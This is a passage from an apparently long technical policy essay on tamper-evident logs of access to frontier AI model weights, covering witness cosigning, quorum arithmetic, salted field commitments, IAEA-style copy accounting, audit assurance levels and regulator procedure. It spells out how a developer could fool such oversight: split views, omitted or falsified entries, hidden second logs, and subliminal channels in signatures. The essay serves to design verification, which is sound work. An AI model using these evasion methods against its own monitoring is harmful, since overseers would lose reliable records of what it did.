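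| Show a split view | Shows the partner a log with the transfer and the regulator a log without it | A quorum of witnesses that both of them rely on |
| Omit the access | Never enters the transfer | An independent record of the transfer |
| Enter false details | Logs the transfer as a copy to research server 40 | Network records, or an inspection of server 40 |
| Disclose selectively | Logs the transfer truthfully in a second log that the regulator doesn't know about | A stated scope that an inspector can compare with the company's models and machines |

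Cosigning catches a developer that rewrites a log entry or shows different versions of the log to different parties. The hashes stay consistent if the developer omits an entry, records a false detail or keeps a second log, so a company that plans its lie in advance will use one of these methods.

Witnesses still make such a lie riskier, because the company can't revise what it entered in March. If an employee produces an email in May about the transfer, the company can't add the missing entry and claim it was there all along.

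Companies have entered false details in trusted records before. In 2016 browser makers caught the certification authority WoSign backdating certificates to get around a ban on an outdated hash function. Witnesses to a weight-access log can catch a false date, but they can't detect when a developer misstates where the weights were sent.

Selective disclosure can mislead people without a single false entry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that frontier developers keep many versions of their models, including internal research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and weights transferred to a data center that a customer controls. An auditor can correctly find that the best-known model is under tight control and miss a riskier version elsewhere. A checkpoint helps a little because it records the log's length, so a regulator who receives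 4,980 entries from a log of 5,000 knows that 20 are missing. It does not reveal entries that the developer keeps in a separate log.

### Records the developer doesn't control

An outsider can find an omission or a false detail only by comparing the log with a second record of the same events. A cloud host can supply one, because it owns the machines and can record which servers read a storage volume and how much data left the building. The host can't distinguish encrypted weights from encrypted training data, but if it reports that a terabyte left at 14:00 on Tuesday and the log shows no transfer then, the developer has to explain what the data was. The host may not be very independent, however. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing power and have invested in it. Google and Meta largely run their own data centers, so many of their models have no outside host.

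A key custodian can refuse access to the weights as well as record it. But training produces the weights unencrypted on machines the developer controls, so the developer can save a copy before the weights are encrypted. The custodian's record is therefore most useful if outsiders also watched the end of the training run.

Hardware attestation moves some of the trust to the chip's manufacturer. Some chips can sign a report of the software they have loaded, using a key the manufacturer built in, and the report can include a hash of the weights. An outsider can then confirm that a particular machine loaded a particular version of M without relying on the developer's software. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking that the models a company serves match approved hashes, ideally through a channel the hardware enforces.

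But the developer has the chips in its own building and has plenty of time to tamper with them. In 2025 researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors with less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the memory connection. For the strictest audits, Brundage and colleagues propose destroying samples of the hardware to look for tampering. An auditor also learns nothing from attestation about a server that never sends a report.

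Short-notice inspections are better at finding unreported use of a model than unreported possession. Inspectors have little hope of finding an unused copy, because a one-terabyte disk fits in a pocket. Serving a frontier model to many users takes racks of chips with power and cooling, which are much harder to hide.

Employees may know about a copy that no machine recorded, and why it exists. Brundage and colleagues include bounties for whistleblowers who reveal theft or computing power that the company has not accounted for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission runs a similar scheme for financial fraud, which can pay informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. One employee's word is weak evidence, but if the employee names a server and a date, an inspector can compare them with a cosigned log.

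Governments may also come to hold some of these records. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a reported US framework for reviewing models before release. A submitted model would sit for up to 30 days in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. If the government keeps that log, it will have an independent record of access to that copy during the review, but not of access to the developer's other copies.

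### Trusting a device on someone else's soil

Most of these records come from equipment on the developer's premises, where the developer could interfere with it. Arms-control negotiators faced the same problem. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on it for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. A country could detect another's tests with seismic sensors sealed in boreholes on the other country's territory. The inspecting country feared that the host would replace a suspicious signal with a quiet one. The host would not let encrypted messages leave, because it feared the equipment would use them to send home other information.

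In Simmons's approach, the sensor sent each reading in plain text with an authentication code computed from a secret key sealed inside the sensor. The host could read every message before it left but couldn't change one without the inspector noticing.

A regulator's device in an AI developer's data center could work the same way. Once a minute, it might send a short, digitally signed message in an agreed format, containing, for example, the number of bytes that left the building. The developer would read each message and pass it on. If the developer held one back, the regulator would see a gap.

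In 1983 Simmons also published a weakness that he called the subliminal channel. Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so one message has a vast number of valid signatures. A dishonest device can choose a signature that encodes a secret, and the host will see nothing wrong. Suppose the regulator's device can hide 256 bits in each signature and sends one signature a minute. It would need about 59,000 years to leak the 8 trillion bits of model M, but only one message to leak a 256-bit decryption key. The device should therefore have no access to such keys, and should use a method that allows only one valid signature for each message, such as BLS.

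The host also fears that the inspector will forge a reading to accuse it. In his later work, Simmons had several parties authenticate the same data so that none of them could forge or disown a reading alone. An AI developer could read each message and then add its own signature, and a court could later check both signatures.

### Counting copies like plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, relies heavily on bookkeeping. Its inspectors start with the amount in stock at the beginning of a period, add what arrived or was produced, subtract what left, and compare the result with the stock they find at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for".

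The same calculation works for copies of weights. Suppose a developer had 12 copies of model M at the start of March and its log shows that it made five and destroyed three. The log implies 14 copies, but an inspector visits all the developer's declared sites and finds 15.

```
copies that should exist   = 12 + 5 − 3 = 14
copies the inspector finds =              15
unaccounted for            = 14 − 15    = −1
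```

For model weights, a surplus of copies is more worrying than a shortfall, because a thief who copies weights leaves the original behind. With plutonium, inspectors worry most about a shortfall, because someone may have taken the missing material. A surplus of weights means that the developer either made a copy it didn't log or logged a deletion that never happened. The extra copy's location can show which. If it is on server 12 and the log shows a deletion there, the deletion entry is false. If it is on a server that appears nowhere in the log, the developer omitted a copy.

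Weights are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because copies come in whole numbers and a difference of one always needs an explanation. A plant that processes plutonium can't measure every gram in its pipes, so the IAEA has to accept small differences between the plant's records and the measured amount.

Recognizing a copy is harder, because if the developer changes a single weight by a tiny amount, the model performs as before but the file has a completely different hash. Inspectors therefore need to compare the weights themselves, or run the suspect file and compare its answers with M's. A count of 14 would not have cleared the developer, because another copy could be at a site it never declared.

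IAEA inspectors regularly verified the nuclear material Iraq had declared but missed a secret weapons program, run partly in buildings near the ones they visited. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the program, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples in countries that accept it.

Inspectors had already used such samples to expose one false declaration. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. The agency's analysis of samples from the plant indicated that the North Koreans had separated plutonium several times. The inspectors found the discrepancy by comparing the country's account with physical traces it had failed to control, without finding any plutonium missing.

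For AI, use of computing power may leave a comparable trace. Brundage and colleagues recommend compute accounting, in which auditors track a company's chips to see whether its declared work explains their use. If a cluster ran at full power through April but the developer declared no work there, the auditors can ask why. This method won't find a copy of the weights that sits unused on a disk, though, because storing it takes almost no computing power.

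### Sampling for omissions

An inspector with an independent record can often find omissions without checking every entry. Suppose a key custodian has recorded every release of M's key, and 1% of those releases are missing from the developer's log. The inspector picks releases at random from the custodian's record and looks for each one in the log.

```
chance that one event is in the log        0.99
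chance that all 459 events are in it       0.99^459 = 0.0099
chance of finding at least one omission    1 − 0.0099 = 0.99, or 99%
```

The number of events to check doesn't depend on the length of the record, as long as the record is much longer than the sample. Checking 459 events works about as well for a record of a million releases as for one of a hundred thousand.

The inspector has to sample events from the custodian's record, because a sample from the developer's log can't reveal events missing from that log. The inspector should also choose the events only after witnesses have cosigned the log for the period. A developer that knew the choice beforehand could log those events and omit the rest.

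Rarer omissions need larger samples. If only 0.1% of accesses are missing, the inspector has to check 4,603 events for the same 99% chance of finding one. If the only omission is a single secret copy among a day's 20,000 accesses, a sample of 459 would include it only 2.3% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at catching a company that routinely leaves out accesses, perhaps because it has exempted a whole team. To catch one secret transfer, a program has to compare the two records in full, which is easy if both use the same reference number for each event. The inspector can then save sampling for checks that need a person, such as visiting a server to see whether it holds what the log entry describes.

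### Four levels of assurance

An outside audit could combine these methods, but most audits assume that the developer is not trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues sort audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence the audits' conclusions deserve. The last column gives their judgment as of January 2026.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Readiness |
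|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine | Long-running concealment; undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
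| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment; material misrepresentations; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several colluding parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure and fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence over several months, but they assume that the areas they sample are typical and that nobody is deceiving them. A carefully falsified custody record could therefore pass an AAL-2 audit.

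AAL-3 auditors may examine any part of the company and would probably find most false records. They still assume that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A developer that controls the machines behind its log is well placed to make the first assumption false. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

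AAL-4 is the only level at which auditors plan for a well-funded company that is trying to beat them. Several teams that share no tools or suppliers verify the same facts, inspectors arrive unannounced, and specialists try to defeat the verification equipment itself. AAL-4 also includes tamper-evident logging across the company's infrastructure, and a weight-access log would be one part of that. Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote. Their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were uncertain and depended on significant investment beginning soon.

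Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that his new institute planned pilot audits. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how third parties can gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights. The topics included secure hardware, physical sensors and proofs that reveal only that a statement is true. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. That makes late 2027 look optimistic for AAL-4.

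### The auditors due by December 31

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 and have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to oversee all of this.

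On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have agreed standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

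These auditors may never examine a custody record. The controls in Mascellino's account cover what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. The account doesn't mention where the weights are or who has copies. The auditors also report to a committee of the company's board. If the board approved the secret transfer in March, a report about it would go to the people responsible.

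As Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor and what independence requires. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the concern has precedent. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for non-audit work.

A developer could still use the accord to make its custody record more credible, but it would have to include the record in the auditor's contract, give the auditor direct access to the host's and key custodian's records, and let the auditor report to a regulator. Some pressure to do this may come from the states. Three have laid the groundwork for third-party audits of frontier models, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

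### Witnesses who would lose by colluding

A witness friendly to the developer is good enough for exposing an intruder, but a developer that wants to show two different histories may ask its friends to sign both. The log therefore needs witnesses who would lose more than they could gain by helping the developer. An insurer that would have to pay for a theft is a good candidate, as is a foreign government that allowed the model into its market because of its custody record. A rival developer would gladly expose a competitor, though two rivals might agree to overlook each other's lapses. An investor or a paid consultant should not have the deciding signature.

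If a witness signs two conflicting checkpoints, the signatures make its guilt easy to prove. A contract can require the witness to pay a large sum if anyone produces both checkpoints.

The quorum must also be large enough to prevent the developer from getting two conflicting versions of a checkpoint cosigned. Suppose there are seven witnesses and at most two are dishonest. If a checkpoint needs five cosignatures, any two groups of five share at least three members, since 5 + 5 − 7 = 3. At least one of those three is honest and will not sign both versions, so the developer can't collect a quorum for each. The five honest witnesses can also keep the log running if the other two refuse to sign. With a quorum of four, two groups might share only one member, who could be dishonest.

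The regulator should be one of the seven, or at least publish the list it relies on, so a partner in another country can use the same list.

### Entries that commit the developer

Entries for ordinary accesses will not do here, because a company can dispute what its log was supposed to cover. At regular intervals the developer should also enter a declaration like this invented one:

```
Scope         every copy of model M, and of any model trained from it,
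              at every site, including partners' sites
Copies        14, each with its location and whether it is encrypted
Key holders   the key service, the outside custodian, two named officers
Signed by     the chief security officer, 31 March, 17:00
```

The scope line makes selective disclosure much harder because an undeclared copy anywhere makes the declaration false, and a named person has signed it. Without that line, a developer with a fifteenth copy could say it belonged to another project with its own records. The list of key holders matters because an encrypted copy is useless without the key.

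The developer can keep these details private until someone needs them. It enters only a hash in the log, computed from the declaration combined with a long random number, and keeps the text and the number. If a regulator asks a year later about March 31, the developer hands over both. The regulator recomputes the hash and compares it with the log entry, so the developer can't substitute a different text.

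But the developer could claim to have lost the random number. The rules should treat an entry that the developer can't or won't open as a discrepancy. Otherwise, losing the number would be the easiest way to hide a false declaration. Financial auditors already follow a similar principle. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when an AI company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw conclusions against it.

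### Telling the regulator first

When the suspect is an intruder, the developer can lead the investigation. If the developer itself may have lied, whoever finds the discrepancy should report it to the regulator before telling the developer. If the developer made its promises in a contract, the other party to the contract should be told first. Guilty managers who learned that an undeclared copy had been found could delete it within minutes, and the next count would match the developer's records.

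The regulator first secures the evidence it can get without the developer's help. It can ask the host and the key custodian to keep their records, and the witnesses to save their latest checkpoints. Then it can visit the site where the extra copy is. The developer may have a duty to report incidents, but the visit does not have to wait for its report.

The developer then needs a fair chance to reply, because many discrepancies will have innocent explanations. A host's clock may be an hour wrong, or the host may have counted its storage service's automatic backup as another copy. The regulator could show the developer the conflicting records and give it ten working days to answer. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors, but no undue influence over the conclusions. Publication should usually wait for the reply, unless a dangerous model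 is in the wrong hands and others need to protect themselves.

A regulator also needs a way to penalize developers that refuse to cooperate. In 1993, after the samples contradicted its declaration, North Korea refused the IAEA access to two sites and announced that it would leave the treaty that required inspections. A developer in a voluntary scheme can likewise leave. A government has more leverage if it buys only from developers that keep a witnessed custody record, because a developer that refused would lose business.

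### What developers may object to

Secrecy is probably the most serious objection. A list of every copy and everyone who holds a key would be very useful to a thief, and the developer would be creating it for outsiders to read. The hashed declarations partly answer this because witnesses never hold the list. Regulators can read the list on the developer's premises, with each inspector seeing only some of the sites. Brundage and colleagues describe a comparable arrangement used by companies considering a merger, in which a separate "clean team" sees the confidential information and takes no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.

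Inspectors don't need to see the weights. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the secret design of what was inside. An information barrier between the detector and the display let through only a simple result, such as a green or red light. A device could likewise compare a file on a server with model M and show only whether they match. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a related use of secure hardware, which keeps each side's secrets from the other during an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues report that these tests covered only small systems not in production use. Even a mature version would leave some risk, because inspectors would know where copies are and a foreign agency could try to recruit them.

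A log with outside witnesses is cheap, but the cost of an audit depends on how much deception it has to withstand. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. A frontier developer can afford that, since training one model costs far more. Delays may concern it more than the expense. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of the security measures they recommend slow down work, which discourages companies from adopting them. Requiring advance approval only for full copies of the weights to new locations would limit the delays.

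A hostile witness might try to stop a developer's work by refusing to sign, but with a quorum of five out of seven, two other witnesses would also have to refuse. It might instead accuse the developer of rewriting the log, but without the developer's key it can't forge the conflicting checkpoints that would prove this.

Witnesses can also leak what little they learn. If a log that usually gains 20 entries a night suddenly gains 2,000, a competitor might infer that a launch is near. The developer can hide such jumps by adding filler entries, each a hash of a random number, so that the log always grows at the same rate. At 100 entries a minute, a year of hashes would take up about 1.7 gigabytes. The developer would have to keep the random numbers and reveal them on request, because a dishonest developer could otherwise label a real access as filler.

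## Whether one log can serve all three purposes

One log can serve all three purposes if the developer seals each field of an entry separately. The security team, the model's owner and a regulator then hold the same entries but read different parts. Such a log doesn't replace independent records, and a developer could easily claim that it proves more than it does.

### Where the three designs conflict

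People who read the log to catch insiders need names, purposes and destinations. A regulator that held all of this would know where the weights are and who can reach them, and so would a thief who broke into the regulator's systems. Directories of encryption keys divide the checking for a similar reason. Meunier explains in *A witness ecosystem* that each user's own device usually checks that user's entries, to protect privacy, while third parties check the structure of the log. But a regulator that suspects the developer can't rely on the developer's staff to do all the reading.

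The choice of witness causes another conflict. An auditor who works with the developer every week knows whom to call at any hour, and will probably react to a missing checkpoint faster than a foreign government would. But because the developer pays the auditor, the auditor's signature is weak evidence when the developer is the suspect.

Frequent checkpoints leave an intruder little time to edit the log, but they also let the witnesses see when it grows. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a public key directory that issues checkpoints up to once a second when entries arrive and once a day when none do, which keeps the witnesses' workload low. If a weight-access log used the same schedule, every witness would see when each access happened.

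The developer can hide this with a fixed schedule and filler entries. It can also send a checkpoint every minute to one nearby witness and every hour to the others, but if the nearby witness is friendly, the two would have up to an hour to remove an embarrassing entry.

### One entry, field by field

Suppose evaluator 12, from an outside firm, reads part of version 3 of model M to test whether someone could strip out its safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defense institute RUSI, describes three levels of access for such evaluators. At the lowest, they can only query the model. At the highest, they can read the weights, which probably allows the most accurate risk assessment but also carries the greatest security risk.

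The table shows an invented entry for this read. The regulator receives a copy of every entry, but in place of some values it gets only a commitment, a hash that the developer can open later by revealing the original value. The witnesses receive checkpoints but no entries.

| Field | Value | Suspect it helps expose | Who sees it in clear | Who sees only a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event, version and hour | Read of M, version 3, Thursday 10:00 to 11:00 | All three | Security team, model's owner, regulator | Nobody |
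| Exact time | 10:20:14 | Intruder | Security team | Model's owner, regulator |
| Person and login | Evaluator 12, security key 9 | Insider, or an intruder with a stolen login | Security team, model's owner | Regulator |
| Purpose and approval | Safeguard test, approval 131 | Insider | Security team, model's owner | Regulator |
| Bytes read | 40 gigabytes | Intruder and insider | Security team, model's owner | Regulator |
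| Machine | Server 44 | All three | Security team | Model's owner, regulator |
| Expiry | Friday 18:00 | Insider | Security team, model's owner | Regulator |
| Key release number | 88213 | Intruder and developer | Security team, regulator | Model's owner |

The key release number is the main check on the developer. The key custodian assigns a number each time it releases the decryption key, and gives the regulator its own list of these numbers. The regulator can match the whole list against the log without learning who read the weights or why. If number 88213 appears in both, the regulator has no reason to ask for the evaluator's name.

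The machine field stays sealed because a full list of machines is what would help a thief most. Before visiting a site, an inspector can have the developer unseal that field for that site's entries only. The expiry helps with access persistence, one of the seven risks that Hurel and colleagues list for outside evaluations.

Every entry should have the same number of sealed fields, even if some are empty. If only accesses by AI agents had a field for the person who started the run, anyone who had the sealed entries could count the agents' accesses. The IETF's standard for digital credentials recommends adding decoy hashes when the number of fields could reveal information.

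Sealing doesn't stop two readers from combining what they have seen. According to the IETF standard, people who do this can recognize the same credential whichever fields its holder revealed to each of them. Log entries have the same weakness, because someone on the model owner's team who knows that evaluator 12 made entry 5,021 could find a corrupt inspector who knows that entry 5,021 refers to server 44. The developer should therefore add a new entry each time someone opens sealed information. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes a similar suggestion for records of how companies build and deploy language models, so that a later reviewer can see who inspected which evidence.

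### Why a plain hash is not enough

A single field is much easier to guess than a whole entry. If the developer has 5,000 employees and contractors, a dishonest official with the staff directory can hash every name in less than a second and see which one matches. Valsorda rejected plain hashes of email addresses for this reason.

The remedy is again to hash the value together with a long random number, called a salt:

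```
plain hash     H("evaluator 12")
salted hash    H(salt, "person", "evaluator 12")
```

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, the same IETF standard by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, recommends a salt of 128 random bits. The official would then have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts for each name. The developer reveals the field by handing over the salt and the name, as it would for a hashed declaration.

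Each field in each entry needs its own salt. If one salt covered the whole entry, opening the purpose would also reveal the salt for the person, and the official could go back to guessing names. Reusing a salt across entries would give evaluator 12 the same hash every time and show which entries refer to the same person.

Sometimes a regulator wants to see that pattern, for example that one unnamed person has read every model the developer owns. Valsorda's directory uses a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. The same name always gives the same result, so someone reading the log can link one person's entries without learning who the person is. But opening one entry identifies the person in all of that person's other entries. A developer could limit this by changing the secret key every month.

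The developer has to keep the salts and values for as long as anyone may ask for them. For 20,000 entries a day with seven sealed fields each, the salts take up only about 0.8 gigabytes a year and the hashes about 1.6. Valsorda's directory saves the original value before it writes the log entry, because a value lost in a crash would look the same as one the operator refused to show. A weight-access log should do the same. It should also keep the salts on a different system from the sealed entries, since a thief with both could guess most of the fields.

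The developer can erase a former evaluator's name by deleting it and its salt, but the regulator would then count the field as a discrepancy. The developer and regulator therefore need to agree in advance when each field may expire.

### Sealing a full declaration

Arms-control researchers have designed a similar scheme for a harder case. In talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons, the United States wanted a complete list of sites at the start. North Korea had reason to fear that the list would become a target list if the talks failed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed that North Korea commit to the whole list at once and reveal it site by site.

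Their design lays a grid of 151,200 points over the country and gives each point a leaf in a hash tree. Each leaf holds a commitment either to the details of a site or to the statement that nothing is there. They expected 100 to 200 real sites, which nobody could pick out among the sealed leaves. The details of each site are sealed in layers. Opening the outer layer shows the type of facility and its status, while the numbers of warheads and missiles stay sealed until an inspection approaches.

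If the United States suspected a site that North Korea hadn't revealed, it could ask whether the site's coordinates were on the list. North Korea could prove the answer without revealing any other entry. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) develops this idea for inventories, where each side can challenge the other's past commitments.

A developer could give each of its machines a leaf that records which copies of the weights the machine holds, or that it holds none. This is better than hashing the whole custody declaration as one text, which the developer would have to open in full. If an employee tells the regulator about an undeclared copy on server 31, the developer has to open only the leaf for server 31. If that leaf lists no copies and an inspector finds the copy, the declaration was false.

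Philippe and colleagues still rely on inspections to establish that the declaration is correct and complete.

An outside party can also require a log entry that it can't read. *Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (2023) describes Larch, a system that splits a user's login secret between the user's device and a log service. The service contributes its part only after it receives an encrypted record of where the user is logging in. Every successful login therefore leaves a record, but the service doesn't learn which website it was for.

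A key custodian could hold part of the decryption key for the weights on the same terms. It would know that an access took place without knowing which model or machine was involved. This would make it harder to leave an access out of the log, but only if the access needs the key.

### How many witnesses have to sign

Requiring five cosignatures out of seven works because any two groups of five overlap. The same count gives a rule for any *n* witnesses when each checkpoint needs *k* cosignatures. A developer that wants two conflicting checkpoints accepted has to collect *k* signatures for each:

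```
signatures needed for two checkpoints       2k
witnesses available                          n
witnesses that must sign both, at least     2k − n
```

An honest witness never signs two conflicting versions of the log. If each version needs signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses, a split view is impossible as long as fewer than 2*k* − *n* witnesses are corrupt. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) proves the rule in a slightly different form, requiring 2*F* + 1 signatures from 3*F* + 1 witnesses, of which *F* may be corrupt.

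A high threshold makes the log more vulnerable to outages, because the log can't get a valid checkpoint when more than *n* − *k* witnesses are offline. The last column of the table assumes that each witness is offline 1% of the time, that their outages are unrelated and that none refuses to sign.

| Witnesses (*n*) | Cosignatures needed (*k*) | Must sign both | Corrupt witnesses it withstands | Stops when this many are offline | Time without a quorum per year |
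|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8.6 hours |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 18 days |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 minutes |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 minutes |

With three signatures out of five, one corrupt witness is enough for a split view. The developer gets that witness to sign both versions of the log, two honest witnesses to sign the first, and the other two to sign the second. Requiring four signatures withstands two corrupt witnesses, but the log stops whenever two are offline. Requiring five out of seven gives the same protection and cuts downtime from 8.6 hours a year to 18 minutes, so adding witnesses seems better than demanding perfect uptime from a few. In simulations, Meiklejohn and colleagues similarly found that a log needs more witnesses when they are less reliable.

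Corrupt witnesses can also refuse to sign. Suppose *f* witnesses are corrupt and may refuse, and another *h* honest ones happen to be offline. Enough witnesses must remain to reach the threshold, and the overlap must still contain an honest one:

```
enough left to sign        k ≤ n − f − h
honest witness in overlap  2k − n ≥ f + 1
together                   n ≥ 3f + 2h + 1
```

To withstand one corrupt witness and one outage at the same time, the developer needs six witnesses and a threshold of four. To withstand two corrupt witnesses and one outage, it needs nine and a threshold of six.

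How many witnesses the log should require depends on the suspect. Witnesses have no motive to help an outside thief, so requiring three out of five is reasonable against intruders and rarely stops the log. The number hardly matters for an insider who misuses permitted access, because the people who read the log have to catch that person. If the developer is the suspect, requiring four out of five or five out of seven is safer, because some witnesses may be friendly to the developer.

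A developer can set a different signature threshold for each party that relies on the log. If one party requires *a* signatures out of *n* witnesses and another requires *b*, at least *a* + *b* − *n* witnesses must have signed for both. For example, the security team could act on three signatures out of five within seconds, while the regulator waits until the end of the day for all five. The overlap is then 3 + 5 − 5 = 3, so at least one honest witness has signed for both even if two are corrupt. A witness that was offline at noon can sign the evening checkpoint, which also covers the earlier entries.

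In a more lopsided example from Valsorda, users accept signatures from any three of ten witness operators. The people who monitor the log then need signatures from at least eight to guarantee that the two sets of signers share at least one operator (3 + 8 − 10 = 1). An overlap of one protects them only if none of the ten is corrupt.

The arithmetic also eases the conflict over friendly witnesses. Only the number of corrupt witnesses matters, so the developer can include an auditor who reacts quickly as long as the regulator counts that auditor as possibly corrupt. The regulator should count owners rather than machines. In *Named policies for Sigsum*, Rudberg (2026) describes three witnesses for the Sigsum log that are run by three companies, and acknowledges as a weakness that all three companies have the same parent, which could order them all to sign a split view.

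### Parties that rely on different witnesses

All of this assumes that everyone picks signatures from the same list of witnesses. In a November 2022 discussion on Sigsum's mailing list, Niels pointed out that if a user and a monitor trust entirely different witnesses, the log can show each set of witnesses a different tree "with no one noticing". Meiklejohn and colleagues prove protection against split views only for parties that use the same set, and they leave changes to the set for future research.

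Partial overlap between witness lists helps less than one might expect. If a European regulator and an American partner each rely on four signatures out of five, from lists that share some witnesses, the same counting applies to the combined list.

| Witnesses on both lists | Different witnesses in total | Must sign for both parties | Corrupt witnesses it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
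| 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | Split view possible even if all are honest |

Two regulators could easily end up in the bottom row if each prefers witnesses from its own country. Sigsum now publishes named lists of witnesses, and Rudberg explains that the contents of a named list should never change, so a new list gets a new name. A developer's contracts with its regulators and partners could all cite the same name, so that nobody uses a different list by accident.

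Where governments can't agree on a list, the witnesses can publish the checkpoints they sign, as Syta and colleagues recommended. The American partner can then compare its checkpoints with those the European witnesses saw. Publication would also show outsiders how fast the log grows, so the witnesses might wait a month before publishing, or the developer might add filler entries to hide the real rate. Niels suggested making split views harder still by letting a witness stay anonymous until the log has committed to a checkpoint, so that the developer can't choose which version to send based on who is asking.

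A new regulator also needs more than the latest signature. Niels argued that a single cosignature shows little about the log's past, because it might be the first that witness ever gave. Two cosignatures from the same witness show that everything in the smaller log is still in the larger one. Another participant thought even one cosignature gives some information about the log. Either way, a regulator who joins in June and wants to know about March should also ask for the witnesses' March signatures.

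### Three ways to arrange the logs

The developer could keep one log with sealed fields, as in the example. It could also keep a separate log for each suspect and link the logs by hashes, or keep an ordinary internal log and send out only its checkpoints.

*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes a design for logs of software packages in which log A enters its signed tree roots in log B, which acts as A's witness. A monitor that follows both logs recomputes A's roots from A's entries and compares them with those in B. A mismatch reveals a split view. Log B's operator can't fabricate evidence against A's operator, because it can't forge A's signature. It also can't omit a root undetected, because A's operator holds a signed promise to include it.

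| | One log with sealed fields | Separate logs linked by hashes | Internal log, checkpoints sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator holds | Every entry, with most fields sealed | The custody log and the roots of the others | Checkpoints only |
| Can it see one field alone? | Yes | Only if that log seals its fields | No, the developer has to show the whole entry |
| What a thief gets from the regulator | Counts, hours and any opened fields | The custody log | Almost nothing |
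| Main weakness | One fault affects all three uses | The same access may appear in one log and be missing from another | The regulator can't choose entries to check without the developer's help |
| Best suited to | A developer that expects outside checks | Several companies that share custody of the weights | A developer mainly worried about intruders |

The advantage of separate logs is that each can have its own administrators, witnesses and deletion rules, and a software bug in one doesn't stop the others. Ojewale and colleagues propose a related arrangement for companies that can't share their raw records. Each company publishes signed references to its events, along with a few harmless details such as hashes and version numbers, so that an auditor can trace a model from one company to the next. If a developer and its cloud host both keep logs, such links are probably the only practical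 option.

Within one company, though, separate logs may disagree. Evaluator 12's read would appear in the insider log with a name and in the custody log with a key release number. If the custody log lacked the read, the company could blame a failed transfer between the two. The hashes would show that neither log had changed, but someone would still have to compare the logs every day to check that they agree.

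The internal log is the cheapest and reveals the least information, but its format is hard to change. If the developer writes Thursday's entry as plain text, it can never show a regulator the key release number without the evaluator's name, because the tree contains one hash of the whole line. A developer that starts with an internal log should therefore seal each field separately from the first day, even if it has no plan to show the entries to anyone. It can then give a regulator the sealed entries without rebuilding the log.

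### The case for one log and the risk of false assurance

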